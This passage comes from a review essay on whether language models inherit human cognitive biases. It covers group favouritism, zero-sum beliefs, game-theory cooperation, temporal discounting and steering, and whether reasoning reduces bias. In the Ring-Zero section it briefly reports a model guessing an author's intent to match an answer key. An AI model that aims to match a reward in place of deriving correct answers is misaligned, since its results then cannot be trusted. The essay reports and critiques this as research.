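GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 gained little or nothing when the dissimilar agent answered correctly. Qwen3-8B gained 22 points in that case, but 58 when the similar agent was right.

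Similarity mattered less when only one agent gave an answer. GPT-4o adopted a similar agent's error 38% of the time and a dissimilar agent's 31%. For Qwen3-8B the figures were 76% and 73%, so it usually adopted the error whether or not the agent was similar. Similarity therefore seems to have mattered mainly when the model had to choose between two conflicting answers.

Following a similar agent could sometimes be reasonable. In Lei and colleagues' sample prompt, the model plays a software engineer who values logic, the similar agent is a data scientist who values analytical thinking, and the dissimilar agent is an artist who prefers intuition. Anyone might trust the data scientist on a technical question, whatever group they belonged to. If the characters assigned to the model were varied enough, expertise would favour the dissimilar agent just as often. The experiment would be more convincing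 if Lei and colleagues had reported separately the cases where the dissimilar agent had the relevant expertise.

GPT-4o's preference was stronger in subjects where it was less accurate (a correlation of −0.70 between accuracy and the tribe coefficient across 57 subjects). Lei and colleagues interpret this as the model falling back on a shortcut when a question is hard. They did not compare the models with people or change any training data, so the shortcut could have come from human text or developed independently of it.

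### Preferring text written by models

If language models count as a group, they might favour one another. Laurito and colleagues reported in *PNAS* in 2025 that models choosing between products, academic papers or films tended to prefer those described by a language model over those described by a person.

Familiarity could produce the same choices as in-group favouritism. Models' writing is more predictable to other models than human writing is, and *Is the Judge Its Twin?* found that models' preference for predictable text changes little after pretraining. A model could therefore prefer a description written by another model without recognising that a model wrote it.

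Changing the stated author while keeping the text the same would help to show whether a model's preference comes from in-group favouritism or from familiarity with the wording. Favouritism should make the preference change with the stated author, whereas familiarity should not. Either would put people who write their own descriptions at a disadvantage.

### Zero-sum beliefs in people

In-group favouritism and zero-sum thinking often occur together in people. Someone who thinks another group can gain only at their own group's expense has a reason to oppose that group, even without disliking its members. *The psychology of zero-sum beliefs* (Davidai and Tepper, 2023) reviews research on how such beliefs arise. Some psychologists treat them as a general outlook on life, and others as separate beliefs about particular subjects such as trade or immigration. The general outlook and the specific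 beliefs can reinforce each other.

Some researchers measure zero-sum beliefs by asking people whether they agree with statements such as "A stronger Chinese economy means a weaker US economy". Agreeing is not always a mistake. One statement is that the more the government spends on Democratic-leaning states, the less it can spend on Republican-leaning ones, which is true if the budget is fixed. Other researchers ask whether a transaction leaves the buyer and the seller better or worse off. People tend to think that buyers are less likely to benefit than sellers, although buyers would normally refuse a deal that harmed them.

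In negotiations, the same error is known as the fixed-pie bias. Suppose two companies are negotiating over a delivery date and the length of a warranty, and getting its way on each issue is worth the following to each side:

| Issue | Value to the buyer | Value to the seller |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery date | 60 | 20 |
| Warranty | 20 | 60 |

If a buyer and a seller meet halfway on both delivery date and warranty, each gets 40. If the buyer gets its preferred delivery date and the seller its preferred warranty, each gets 60. Negotiators who assume that the other side's interests are directly opposed to their own may never look for the second deal.

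Davidai and Tepper group the causes of zero-sum beliefs under three headings:

- **Threat.** Americans often believe that China gains at the expense of the United States, but are less likely to believe that it gains at the expense of other countries. Reassuring them of their own country's advantage weakens the belief.
- **Scarcity.** Zero-sum beliefs are more common when the economy is weak, and gloomy economic forecasts strengthen them. It is enough for people to think that something is scarce, as when they assume that there is a fixed number of jobs.
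- **Lack of deliberation.** The money that a buyer hands over is easy to see, while the later benefits of the purchase take more thought. People are less likely to think in zero-sum terms if they have studied economics, have to explain their reasoning or consider long-term effects.

Some psychologists argue that zero-sum beliefs evolved when people competed for limited food. Davidai and Tepper object that people are less likely to see barter as zero-sum than purchases with money, even though barter is closer to how our ancestors traded.

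A language model has no income or status to lose, so it could show the effects of threat and scarcity only by reproducing how people write about them. A model that answers without working through a problem more closely resembles a person who doesn't deliberate. Davidai and Tepper also suggest that zero-sum claims spread more easily because they are simpler. "Immigrants take jobs", for example, is shorter than an explanation of how immigration affects prices and investment. If such claims are more common in the training text, a model would learn to predict them. But Davidai and Tepper offer this only as a hypothesis about conversation and the media, and training text also includes economics textbooks that explain why trade can benefit both sides.

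### Cooperation in games

Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, had 25 models from seven developers play 38 games from game theory. One was the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Affonso's prompts described the options with neutral letters and stated the payoffs, which were, in points:

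| | The other player cooperates | The other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | You get 3, they get 3 | You get 0, they get 5 |
| You defect | You get 5, they get 0 | You get 1, they get 1 |

The models' cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% (GPT-5 Nano) to 71.5% (Claude Opus 4.6). People cooperate about 37% of the time when they play such a game once, but the comparison is rough because the models played ten rounds and could see the earlier ones.

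Cooperation also changed between generations. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash cooperated 8.3% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash 28.5% and Gemini 3 Flash 56.8%. Among OpenAI's models, cooperation fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, though part of that decline reflects the change from Mini models to the smaller Nano ones. Among the Mini models, it fell from 50.3% to 38.5% and then 6.3%, while the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time.

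Which developer made a model explained more of the variation in cooperation than the model's size, generation or reasoning ability. Affonso concludes that cooperation depends mainly on how each developer trains its models. All the models learn from large amounts of human text, so a general human tendency in that text could not explain such large differences between developers. Affonso's data do not show which stage of training is responsible, and developers also use different pretraining data.

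Low cooperation is not evidence of zero-sum thinking. Defecting earns 5 points instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if they defect. A player who cares only about their own points will defect in a single round, even if they know that mutual cooperation would earn both players more than mutual defection. The same reasoning applies to the last of ten rounds, when the other player can no longer retaliate. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine but never in round ten, which would make little sense for a player who believed that cooperation could not benefit both sides. In Affonso's example of GPT-5 Nano's reasoning, the reason given for defecting is that it is the "dominant strategy", not that the other player's gain would be the model's loss.

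The bargaining results are another reason for doubt. One might expect a model with a general zero-sum outlook to defect often and also demand a large share in negotiations. Affonso found no link between the two behaviours across the models, although OpenAI's newest models did tend to demand more.

Suppose instead that a model can give another player 10 points at no cost to itself, and that nothing else follows from the choice. The two tests separate different motives:

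| What the player wants or believes | Prisoner's dilemma, one round | Free help |
|---|---|---|
| Wants as many points as possible | Defects | Has no reason either way |
| Wants the highest total for both players | Cooperates | Helps |
| Wants to finish ahead of the other player | Defects | Withholds help |
| Believes that the other player's gain is its own loss | Defects | Withholds help |

Withholding free help is therefore closer to zero-sum thinking than defection is, but it still does not prove a mistaken belief. A model might aim to win, as an agent trained through zero-sum self-play would, or it might have no preference between the outcomes and simply tend to answer "no". To test for the belief, researchers could ask the model how many points each player would have after the help. A model that aimed to win would correctly answer that its own total would stay the same, while one with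 a zero-sum belief would answer that it would fall.

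## Temporal discounting in language models

Hyperbolic discounting counts as a bias because it makes people reverse their plans, not because it makes them impatient. A language model with this bias would need a stable discount curve, a rule for how much value a reward loses as the delay grows. The curve would have to fall quickly at first and then flatten out. Some models' choices fit such a curve, but many models make choices that no discount curve can describe.

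### From choices to a discount curve

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked models to choose between $1,000 now and a sum between $500 and $30,000 after a delay of 1 to 60 months. For each delay, they fitted a logistic curve to the choices to show how the probability of waiting rises with the delayed sum. The sum at which this probability reaches 50% is the indifference point. If a model is indifferent between $1,000 now and $2,300 in a year, a dollar in a year is worth 1,000/2,300, or about 43 cents, today. These values at different delays form the discount curve, and the researchers fitted an exponential and a hyperbolic formula to it.

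Here is such a fit with invented indifference points:

| Delay (months) | Worth as much as $1,000 now | Value today of a delayed dollar | Hyperbola, k = 0.1 per month | Exponential, δ = 0.933 per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,120 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| 6 | $1,550 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| 12 | $2,300 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| 36 | $4,400 | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| 60 | $7,200 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.02 |

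The hyperbola differs from the observed values by 0.014 on average. The exponential curve differs by 0.065, even with the best-fitting δ. This curve matches the first year well but then falls much too low.

GPT-4o's choices fit a hyperbolic curve closely and an exponential curve poorly. Mazeika and colleagues compared several models and found that the hyperbolic fit improved with scale while the exponential fit got worse. They concluded that larger models place considerable weight on the future, but the shape of the curve does not show this, because a hyperbolic chooser's patience depends on its discount rate, k. The hyperbolic chooser in the table would take $1,000 now over $2,000 in a year, even though it values a payment five years away about nine times as highly as the exponential chooser does.

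Mazeika and colleagues also excluded models without a consistent discount curve from their main analysis, so the trend with scale describes only models that chose as if they had one.

### A hyperbolic curve without a change of plan

The sooner payment in this experiment was always available immediately, so the researchers could not observe a preference reversal. They could only infer one from the curve, and the inference fails if the chooser discounts delayed payments because they might never arrive.

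Suppose someone has no preference for early payment but thinks the offer could fall through at any time. The daily risk rate is constant but unknown, and the person's beliefs about it follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.2 per day. The probability that a payment due in D days arrives is then 1/(1 + 0.2D), the same hyperbola as in the first section. This person prefers 100 now to 110 tomorrow, but 110 on day 31 to 100 on day 30. If the offer still stands on day 30, they have learned that the risk is probably low. The offer then has a 7/7.2, or 97%, chance of lasting another day, so the 110 is worth about 107 and they wait as planned.

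The test in Malberg and colleagues' benchmark would count this person as biased, because it compares near dates with distant ones and never presents the same pair again later. Models also answer on a seven-point scale, so a positive score can reflect a weaker preference for the early reward rather than a full reversal. The positive average score is therefore only weak evidence of inconsistency. Stating that both payments are certain would make the test stricter.

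Models associate delay with risk. In *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?*, Goli and Singh (2023) had GPT-4 explain its choices between an earlier and a later payment. Its explanations mentioned risk and uncertainty more often as the time between the payments grew.

### Impatience in older models

Goli and Singh asked the versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 available in 2023 to choose between 1,000 tokens in a month and a larger sum 1 to 36 months after that. The larger sum was equivalent to earning interest of 5% to 200% a year. They delayed the first payment to remove the appeal of being paid immediately. Even so, GPT-3.5 chose the later payment only 22% of the time, and GPT-4 only 16%.

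GPT-3.5's choices depended on the delay but not on the interest rate. At the longest delay, the later payment was 1,157 tokens at the lowest rate and 27,000 at the highest, a difference that should matter to anyone who discounts at a steady rate. GPT-3.5 responded to the size of the payments when both came at the same time. Goli and Singh call such preferences lexicographic, meaning that time comes first and the amount matters only when the times are equal. The label is inexact because a chooser with strictly lexicographic preferences would always take the earlier payment.

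GPT-4 responded to interest, but its annual discount rate was above 100% in every language tested. In English, with rewards in dollars, the rate was an estimated 119%, compared with 4–30% in earlier experiments with people. Asking GPT-4 to think step by step raised the share of choices for the later reward from 16% to 34.5%.

Ross, Kim and Lo (2024), in *LLM economicus?*, also found that older models were more impatient than people. They offered models a choice between $1,000 after a delay of one month to 50 years and a smaller sum at once. Each model first had to pass a competence test, which checked that it preferred some money to none and valued money less the longer it had to wait. Only three of the nine models passed, including GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, and all three discounted future money more steeply than people do.

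Ross and colleagues called the models "much more irrational than rational" in their time discounting, but acknowledged that economists have not agreed on a rational discount rate. Ross and colleagues fitted only the hyperbolic formula, and Goli and Singh fitted only the exponential one, so neither study shows which formula describes the models better.

### Choices that no discount curve describes

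A more basic test is whether a model asks for more money when it has to wait longer. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) applied it to small and medium-sized open models in *Sparks of Rationality*. The models chose between a smaller, sooner payment and a larger, later one, with the later payment between 7 and 180 days away. The researchers then fitted a surface to the choices:

P(later) = σ(b₀ + b₁ × delay + b₂ × premium)

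The premium is how much larger the later payment is, in percent, and σ is the logistic function. A longer delay should make waiting less attractive and a larger premium should make it more attractive, so b₁ should be negative and b₂ positive. The premium at which the model is equally likely to choose either payment should then rise with the delay. For a hyperbolic chooser who could have the smaller payment today, this premium is k × delay. With k = 0.01 per day, it is 30% for 30 days and 90% for 90 days.

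Most of the models, including several that wrote a chain of thought, did not show this pattern. The line for Qwen3-4B, a small Alibaba model, sloped downwards even with reasoning turned on, as if a longer wait needed less compensation. The larger Qwen3-8B came closest to ordinary discounting, but it discounted short delays only weakly, and turning its reasoning on or off changed the premium it required.

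Qwen3-4B was much more coherent in other tasks. With reasoning on, it switched from a sure sum to a gamble almost exactly where the gamble's expected value overtook the sure sum. It also showed little sign of loss aversion. Across model families, reasoning increased the share of choices that satisfied four standard requirements of rational choice, such as preferring A to C when one prefers A to B and B to C. A general inability to compare payments therefore cannot explain Qwen3-4B's trouble with delays.

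Models in the same experiments also differed from people in other ways. People usually ask more for an object they own than they would pay for it, which psychologists call the endowment effect. Qwen3-4B did the reverse, asking $5.17 on average for small items such as mugs and notebooks but offering $7.89 to buy them. It also strongly preferred gambles with known odds to those with unknown odds, and in most of the tested models this preference was far stronger than it typically is in people.

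The fitted surface is simple and could miss a more complicated preference. The models were also small by current standards, with at most 70 billion parameters, so the results do not contradict Mazeika and colleagues' finding for GPT-4o. But they show how much a researcher could miss by leaving out models without a consistent curve.

### The same model, patient and impatient

Even when a model appears to have a discount rate, a different way of asking can change it. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, gave models a standard questionnaire of 27 choices between money today and more money later. They then repeated the items while varying the later sum, up to 20 times the immediate one, to find the point at which the answer changed. Their estimates of k, with the sum in 30 days that would be worth as much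 as $100 today, were:

| | k per day | Equivalent sum in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Claude and Gemini, questionnaire | 0.0016 | $105 |
| Qwen3-4B, questionnaire | 0.0025 | $108 |
| People, questionnaire | 0.013 | $139 |
| Qwen3-4B, search (median) | 0.018 | $154 |
| Qwen3-4B, search (mean) | 0.076 | $328 |

On the questionnaire, all the models were much more patient than people, whereas studies of older models found the opposite. But the search made Qwen3-4B look less patient than people, and changing the later sum by a single dollar could change its answers. The questionnaire predates language models, so their training data may include it, along with commentary recommending patience.

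Qwen3-4B had a switching point on only 10 of the 27 items when asked to explain its answers, compared with 26 when it was not. It chose $31 today over $620 in a week, with the explanation that the money would be useful for immediate needs. For Qwen3-8B, asking for explanations raised the number of items with a switching point from 8 to 12.

Larger and newer models can be inconsistent too. Rios-Sialer and colleagues asked 30 models to choose between $20,000 in six months and at least $100,000 in ten years. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the later payment 94% of the time when it came second in the prompt and 17% when it came first. The model was mostly picking the second option, so an overall figure of 55% would wrongly suggest a balanced attitude to time.

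Claude Opus 4.7 chose the later payment more than 90% of the time in either order. GPT-5.4 was also fairly stable, and it chose to wait more often for the larger amount, 62.5% of the time for $100,000 and every time for $300,000. Waiting for $100,000 is worthwhile for anyone who discounts at less than about 18% a year, so GPT-5.4's choices are compatible with an ordinary discount rate. Two amounts are too few to show the shape of a discount curve.

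### Finding and changing a preference inside the model

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also looked for the parts of a network that produce such choices, using Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a version of Qwen3-4B that answers without a chain of thought. In probing, they trained a simple classifier to tell from the network's activations whether a text favours the short or the long term. The classifier was most accurate at layer 26, where it reached 99.2%. In activation patching, they copied activations from the processing of one prompt into the processing of another and measured how the choice changed. Several methods pointed to layers 17 to 35, and especially to the attention component of layer 24.

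When a prompt stated how far ahead to plan, these time horizons appeared in order in the model's activations, from seconds to centuries. The choice between short and long term became readable from the activations only over the few tokens between the user's message and the model's reply.

The researchers then used activation steering, adding the probe's direction to the model's activations or subtracting it while the model was running. Adding it at layer 22 multiplied the odds of a long-term answer over a short-term one by about 3.4, and subtracting it favoured short-term answers. In open-ended writing, adding it shifted the model's focus from urgent problems towards strategy. A somewhat larger addition made the text worse.

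This is good evidence that activations in these layers influence the choice, but the same region also carried information about how reliable a chain of reasoning was, so the layers are not devoted to time. Steering worked best several layers below the one where the probe was most accurate, so the layer where a preference is easiest to read is not necessarily the best place to change it. Steering made answers more or less patient, but the experiment did not test whether they became consistent across delays. Locating a preference also cannot show whether it came from text, labels or something else.

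Prompting is a simpler way to change how a model weighs the future, but it often fails. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) told 12 models to be either future-oriented or present-oriented, then gave them eight choices between small sums at different dates. The largest shift the test could measure was 0.33, from a discount factor of 0.62 to 0.95. Only DeepSeek-Reasoner and Grok-3 mini, both reasoning models, came close. GPT-4o discounted more steeply when told to be future-oriented.

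The answer format may explain some of these failures. Models had to reply with only the number of the first question at which they would switch to the later payment, so a low number meant patience. A model that used high numbers for greater concern about the future would appear impatient. Some models returned the same number in every trial, and others gave widely scattered answers to the same question.

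### Whose preference the answer expresses

A model has no use for money, so a question about which payment it would prefer is ambiguous. In an example from Tak and colleagues, Qwen3-4B had to choose between $20 and $30. In its chain of thought, the model wrote that an AI has no preferences and cannot receive money, and repeatedly concluded that it should answer "indifferent", but it then chose the $30.

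The model could interpret such a question in at least three ways, each with a different standard:

| Task | What a good answer requires |
|---|---|
| Choose for itself | Consistency across dates |
| Advise a user | Consistency, and a fit with the user's needs and the interest available elsewhere |
| Predict what a person would choose | Accuracy, including about people's inconsistencies |

If people discount hyperbolically, a hyperbolic curve is a correct answer to the third task. GPT-4o's curve could therefore mean that the model discounts as people do, or that it took the question to be about people. Goli and Singh told their models to assume they were survey participants and inserted a reply in which the model agreed. GPT-4's extreme impatience would then be an inaccurate prediction of how people answer surveys.

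Ross and colleagues found that a model's choices about risk and loss can depend on the task. GPT-4 became less averse to losses when it played a teenager, but as an adviser it recommended that older people be less averse to losses than teenagers. They did not run this comparison for delayed rewards. Mazyaki and colleagues came closer to doing so by telling models to act as an AI, and the two models that responded well to instructions about time then favoured later payments. To separate the effects of the tasks, researchers would have to give one model the same payments and dates three times, asking once what it would choose, once what it would recommend and once what most people would do.

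### What would point to inheritance

Uncertainty about payment can also produce a hyperbolic curve, so it is better evidence of inheritance if a model reproduces smaller details of human behaviour. For example, people become more impatient when they are sad, and people addicted to heroin discount more steeply than others.

Tak and colleagues tried to induce sadness in models through prompts and activation steering. Several models still did not become steadily more willing to wait as the premium per day rose, which made it hard to test for the human effect of sadness. Rios-Sialer and colleagues told models to answer as a person addicted to heroin. On the questionnaire, the discount rate k rose by a factor of about 1.6 in both Qwen models, close to the roughly twofold difference between the human groups. But when Qwen3-8B explained its answers in this role, it chose to wait on 22 of the 27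 original items and wrote that delaying gratification might help its recovery. It probably learned this from advice about addiction, which describes how people in recovery should behave more than how they actually behave.

German speakers can say "I go to the cinema tomorrow", whereas English usually requires "will" or "going to". Earlier research had found that speakers of languages like German save more and plan further ahead. Goli and Singh tested the older models in their study in 22 languages and found that they also discounted the future less in such languages. GPT-4's estimated annual discount rate was between 172% and 195% in the languages that need no future marker, and between 195% and 221% in the others. With step-by-step reasoning, the two ranges overlapped. The ranking of individual languages also changed considerably between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and between the two ways of prompting.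 This is hard to explain if the models had learned a stable time preference from each language's text.

Later training can also change how a model handles time. Rios-Sialer and colleagues added a deadline to the investment choice that only the six-month payment would meet. With deadlines of one, two and five years, the original Qwen3-4B wrongly chose the ten-year payment 55%, 82% and 92% of the time. The Instruct version made the same mistake about half the time at all three deadlines, almost always by picking whichever option was listed first.

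These experiments used models that had been trained further after pretraining, so they cannot show what pretraining contributed. If human text is the source of hyperbolic discounting, a model with only pretraining should already show it. Further training on text by more patient writers should then flatten the model's discount curve, as training on partisan posts changed the hostility models expressed towards the other party.

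## Whether reasoning from first principles removes bias

Replacing a model's training text or raters is slow and expensive. A model that reasoned from first principles would derive its answers from facts and rules instead of recalling what people usually say, so it might avoid human errors even if its training data contained them.

### Learning from experience instead of people

David Silver and Richard Sutton, two pioneers of reinforcement learning, are the best-known advocates of learning without human examples. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they predict that a new generation of agents will "acquire superhuman capabilities by learning predominantly from experience". Crouse (2025), in *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?*, quotes their argument that what systems can learn from human data in mathematics, coding and science is "rapidly approaching a limit".

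Their example is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that Silver helped to create. It received the rules of chess, Go and shogi but no human games, so it could not have copied the habits of human players. It learned by playing against itself and beat the strongest programs of its time.

According to Physics World, Silver told the Heidelberg Laureate Forum that supplying human knowledge "doesn't really answer the deepest question for AI", which is how it can learn to solve problems for itself. Sequoia Capital, an investor in his new company, says in its announcement *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* that the company will use "no pre-training, no human data". Elon Musk has also promoted reasoning from first principles as an aim for Grok, the chatbot made by his company xAI.

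Silver and Sutton's claim is about ability rather than bias, but a system that never learns from human judgements cannot inherit the errors in them. The argument is strongest for tasks with checkable answers, where training can reward a model for being right and not for sounding human. A system trained without human data can still learn unwanted behaviour from its objective, such as giving too little weight to later rewards because its discount factor is low.

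### A model rewarded for right answers

Most reasoning models are first trained on human text, so reinforcement learning starts from what they learned there. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) applied reinforcement learning to a pretrained model with a trillion parameters, using mathematics problems but no human-written examples of reasoning. Each answer could earn one point for a correct result and one for following the required format. On the 2026 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, the model scored 84.2% after the first stage of training and 92.5% after the second.

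The model's reasoning was full of human mannerisms, including "brain fart" to flag a possible mistake, mild swearing and self-congratulation such as "nailed it". Tang and colleagues suggest that these phrases came from internet forums in the pretraining text, though they did not trace them. The explanation is plausible because the reward did not depend on the style of the reasoning, so training was unlikely to change it.

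The model's response to one confusing problem is more troubling than the slang. It guessed what the problem's author had intended and decided to "wing it". Rewarding the model for matching the answer key reinforces such guesses when they succeed, even though the model is predicting what a person meant instead of deriving the answer.

Tang and colleagues also measured how often at least one of 1,024 attempts solved a problem. This rate rose early in training and then levelled off, while single-attempt accuracy kept rising. They concluded that training first uncovered solutions that pretraining had made possible, then made the model produce them more reliably. In their view, pretrained knowledge sets a firm upper limit on what reinforcement learning can achieve.

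Results from one model cannot establish such a limit, and AlphaZero reached superhuman play starting from random moves. But every game AlphaZero played had a result to learn from. Tang and colleagues' model made 16 attempts at each problem during training, and if all 16 failed, it learned nothing about how to reach the solution.

Their training objective also led the model to write longer answers, a habit that can come from human raters but here arose without them. The first stage gave more weight to longer correct answers, and the model's answers grew longer even on easy problems that it already solved at the first attempt. Doubling the maximum answer length from about 16,000 to 32,000 tokens nearly doubled the average length but barely raised the reward.

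### What a derivation needs

Neglecting a base rate is the kind of error that reasoning can correct. Suppose that 1% of the parts made in a factory are faulty. A scanner flags 90% of faulty parts and 9% of sound ones. How likely is a flagged part to be faulty? A tempting answer is 90%, but the calculation is simple:

- Of 1,000 parts, 10 are faulty and 990 are sound.
- The scanner flags 9 of the faulty parts and about 89 of the sound ones.
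- Of the 98 flagged parts, 9 are faulty, which is about 9%.

A program can check this result and reward a model for reaching it, so training can strengthen the steps that lead to it. Larger models have become more accurate on belief questions of this kind.

The calculation still depends on its premises, so sound reasoning can produce a badly wrong answer. If the question left out the share of faulty parts and the model used a figure of 10% from its training text, the same steps would give 90 faulty parts among 171 flagged ones, or 53%.

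Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, provide evidence of how much premises matter. They tested three small open models on StrategyQA, a set of questions that depend on several unstated facts, both with and without those facts in the prompt:

| Model | Direct answer | With a chain of thought | Direct answer, facts supplied | Chain of thought, facts supplied |
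|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 59.4% | 62.9% | 73.4% | 80.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 64.2% | 66.8% | 76.0% | 81.7% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 57.2% | 60.7% | 71.2% | 73.8% |

A chain of thought added 3 or 4 percentage points, while supplying the facts added 12 to 14. Reasoning could not provide the models with information they lacked or failed to recall.

Questions of preference need a different kind of premise. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, use a choice between two portfolios. One has an expected return of 5% with a standard deviation of 10%, and the other has an expected return of 12% with a standard deviation of 20%. A common way to value such a portfolio is

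value = expected return − (a/2) × variance

where a measures aversion to risk. The safer portfolio is worth 0.05 − 0.005a and the riskier one 0.12 − 0.02a. They are equal when a is about 4.7, so anyone with a lower value should choose the riskier portfolio and anyone with a higher value the safer one. Reasoning can find the number 4.7, but it cannot say what a should be.

If the person delegating the decision does not state a preference, the model has to supply one. Buchanan and Foster asked 12 models to make such choices with a single token, and all were risk-averse to different degrees. The researchers also fine-tuned an open model to specific levels of risk aversion, which they chose rather than derived, and its choices matched those targets closely.

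Reasoning can make a model's preferences more consistent, as it did in *Sparks of Rationality*, but it does not determine what they are. A model might choose one of two portfolios when a question describes their outcomes as gains, and the other when it describes the same outcomes as losses. Reasoning could reveal this conflict, but the model would still need a preference to resolve it.

### Two places where the prior can enter

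Even when reasoning could correct an error, the model has to write the right reasoning and then follow it. If Q is the question, R a text of reasoning and A the answer, then

P(A | Q) = Σ P(R | Q) × P(A | Q, R)

where the sum runs over all the reasoning texts that the model might write. The learned prior can affect the first factor by favouring arguments for the answer that the model already expects. It can affect the second by leading the model to give that answer whatever the argument says.

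Suppose a model gives the biased answer 95% of the time after reasoning that supports it. The prior can then change the final answer as follows:

| Where the prior has an effect | Reasoning supports the biased answer | Biased answer after correct reasoning | Biased answer overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 10% | 5% | 14.0% |
| Only in the reasoning | 70% | 5% | 68.0% |
| Only in the final answer | 10% | 40% | 45.5% |
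| In both | 70% | 40% | 78.5% |

If the same model gave the biased answer 70% of the time without reasoning, then in the last case reasoning would make it more biased. Sampling many reasoning chains and taking the most common answer would not help, because most chains would end in the biased answer.

Wan and colleagues looked for both effects. They measured a model's beliefs by the probabilities of its direct answers, and treated a belief as strong if most of the probability fell on one option. Their detailed analysis covers Mistral 7B on common-sense questions. When the model's belief was strong, its reasoning was shorter and contained more support for one answer and fewer grounds for rejecting the others. The model also more often kept its first answer after reasoning, including when that answer was wrong.

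To isolate the second effect, the experiment had each model read reasoning written by the other. It included only cases where this reasoning contradicted the model's own direct answer but contained enough information to support a different one. On the common-sense questions, OLMo 2 7B followed Mistral's reasoning 50% of the time when its own belief was strong and 78% when it was weak. Mistral followed OLMo's reasoning 51% and 83% of the time, respectively. Both models followed the other's reasoning less often on a set of questions about social situations.

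Holding on to a well-supported belief is not an error, so the behavior Wan and colleagues call confirmation bias may be reasonable. A model is often confident because it is right, and reasoning written by another small model can be wrong. The experiment measured agreement with the reasoning, not accuracy, so it cannot show that the models gave their own beliefs too much weight. It also covered only single passes of reasoning by models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, whereas reasoning models often reconsider their earlier steps.

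The benefit of reasoning also varied between models and tasks. Reasoning raised OLMo's accuracy on the common-sense questions from 62.3% to 76.6%, but lowered Mistral's from 71.1% to 69.0%. Mistral generally had stronger beliefs, which may be why it gained less. On algebra problems, all three models improved by 13 to 28 points.

*Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning* (Pearman, Osborne and colleagues, 2026) tested models for gender stereotypes using questions for which the right response was always that the answer could not be determined. A chain of thought raised Mistral 7B's rate of correct responses from 64% to 95% on one benchmark, but lowered the rate for QwQ, a reasoning model, from 85% to 68% on another. Some chains were logically sound but still led to a stereotyped answer.

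### Kraishan's test of longer reasoning

If deliberation corrects quick, intuitive errors, more of it should reduce bias. Kraishan tested this prediction on the 30 items introduced earlier, using seven models from four families and comparing answers with and without reasoning within each family. Kraishan tested Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1 with reasoning turned on and off. Reasoning cannot be turned off in DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 Thinking, so Kraishan compared them with the related models DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3 Instruct.

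Kraishan set limits of 0, 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 reasoning tokens and made 12,350 calls. The limits were a poor guide to how much the models reasoned. Claude Haiku used an average of 437 tokens at the 1,024-token limit and only 620 at the 8,192-token limit. GPT-5.1 used none at a limit of zero and about 117 at each of the other three, because the service relaying the requests converted those three limits to the same effort level. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 often exceeded the 1,024-token limit. Kraishan therefore based the analysis on the number of tokens each model actually used.

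The main comparison used the size of the bias score, ignoring its sign, so a shift against the human direction counted as much as one towards it:

| Family | Reasoning tokens per answer | Size of bias without reasoning | Size of bias with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 116–118 | 0.243 | 0.299 |
| DeepSeek | 1,555–1,617 | 0.249 | 0.275 |
| Qwen | 1,321–1,440 | 0.287 | 0.301 |

Claude Haiku also scored slightly higher with reasoning. Across the four families, the average difference was +0.031 (95% CI −0.010 to +0.074, p = .157), which could be due to chance. The largest reduction within that interval, 0.010, is only about 4% of a typical score, so reasoning is unlikely to have a substantial benefit on items like these.

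Bias did not reliably shrink with longer reasoning in any model. Claude Haiku's reasoning length varied most clearly with the limit. The size of its bias stayed flat, but its signed score fell by about 0.006 with each doubling of tokens. At that rate, going from no reasoning to 620 tokens would lower the signed score by about 0.05, further from the human direction.

The signed averages for the six biases, with p-values corrected for multiple tests, were:

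| Bias | Average score | p |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | +0.163 | .037 |
| Availability | −0.035 | .256 |
| Escalation of commitment (investing more in a failing project) | −0.070 | .197 |
| Confirmation bias | −0.139 | .227 |
| Framing effect | −0.336 | .010 |
| Loss aversion | −0.586 | .256 |

Anchoring persisted in every model, with scores from +0.11 in Qwen3 Thinking to +0.20 in Claude Haiku without reasoning. Asking the models to repeat the numbers in the prompt before answering lowered anchoring by only 0.015 (p = .057). Scores for framing, escalation, confirmation bias and loss aversion were negative in all seven models, the reverse of the usual bias, but only the framing result was statistically reliable. Reversed framing is still an error, because the answer should not depend on the wording.

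Kraishan suggests that preference training may have pushed models past neutrality, but did not test this. Loss aversion is also a doubtful case because, as Kraishan notes, a chooser who maximised expected value would produce the same reversal on these items. Zero is then not the unbiased score, and a model that calculated expected values more carefully would appear more biased. This could have distorted the main comparison, since loss aversion had by far the largest average score of the six.

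All the items came from one benchmark, with only five for each bias, so even large averages could miss statistical significance. The comparisons for DeepSeek and Qwen involve different models, so differences in training, as well as reasoning, may have affected the results. The reasoning was short, averaging no more than about 3,400 tokens for any item, so the results provide little evidence about what happens when a strong model works on a judgement for much longer.

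### Framing questions with a right answer

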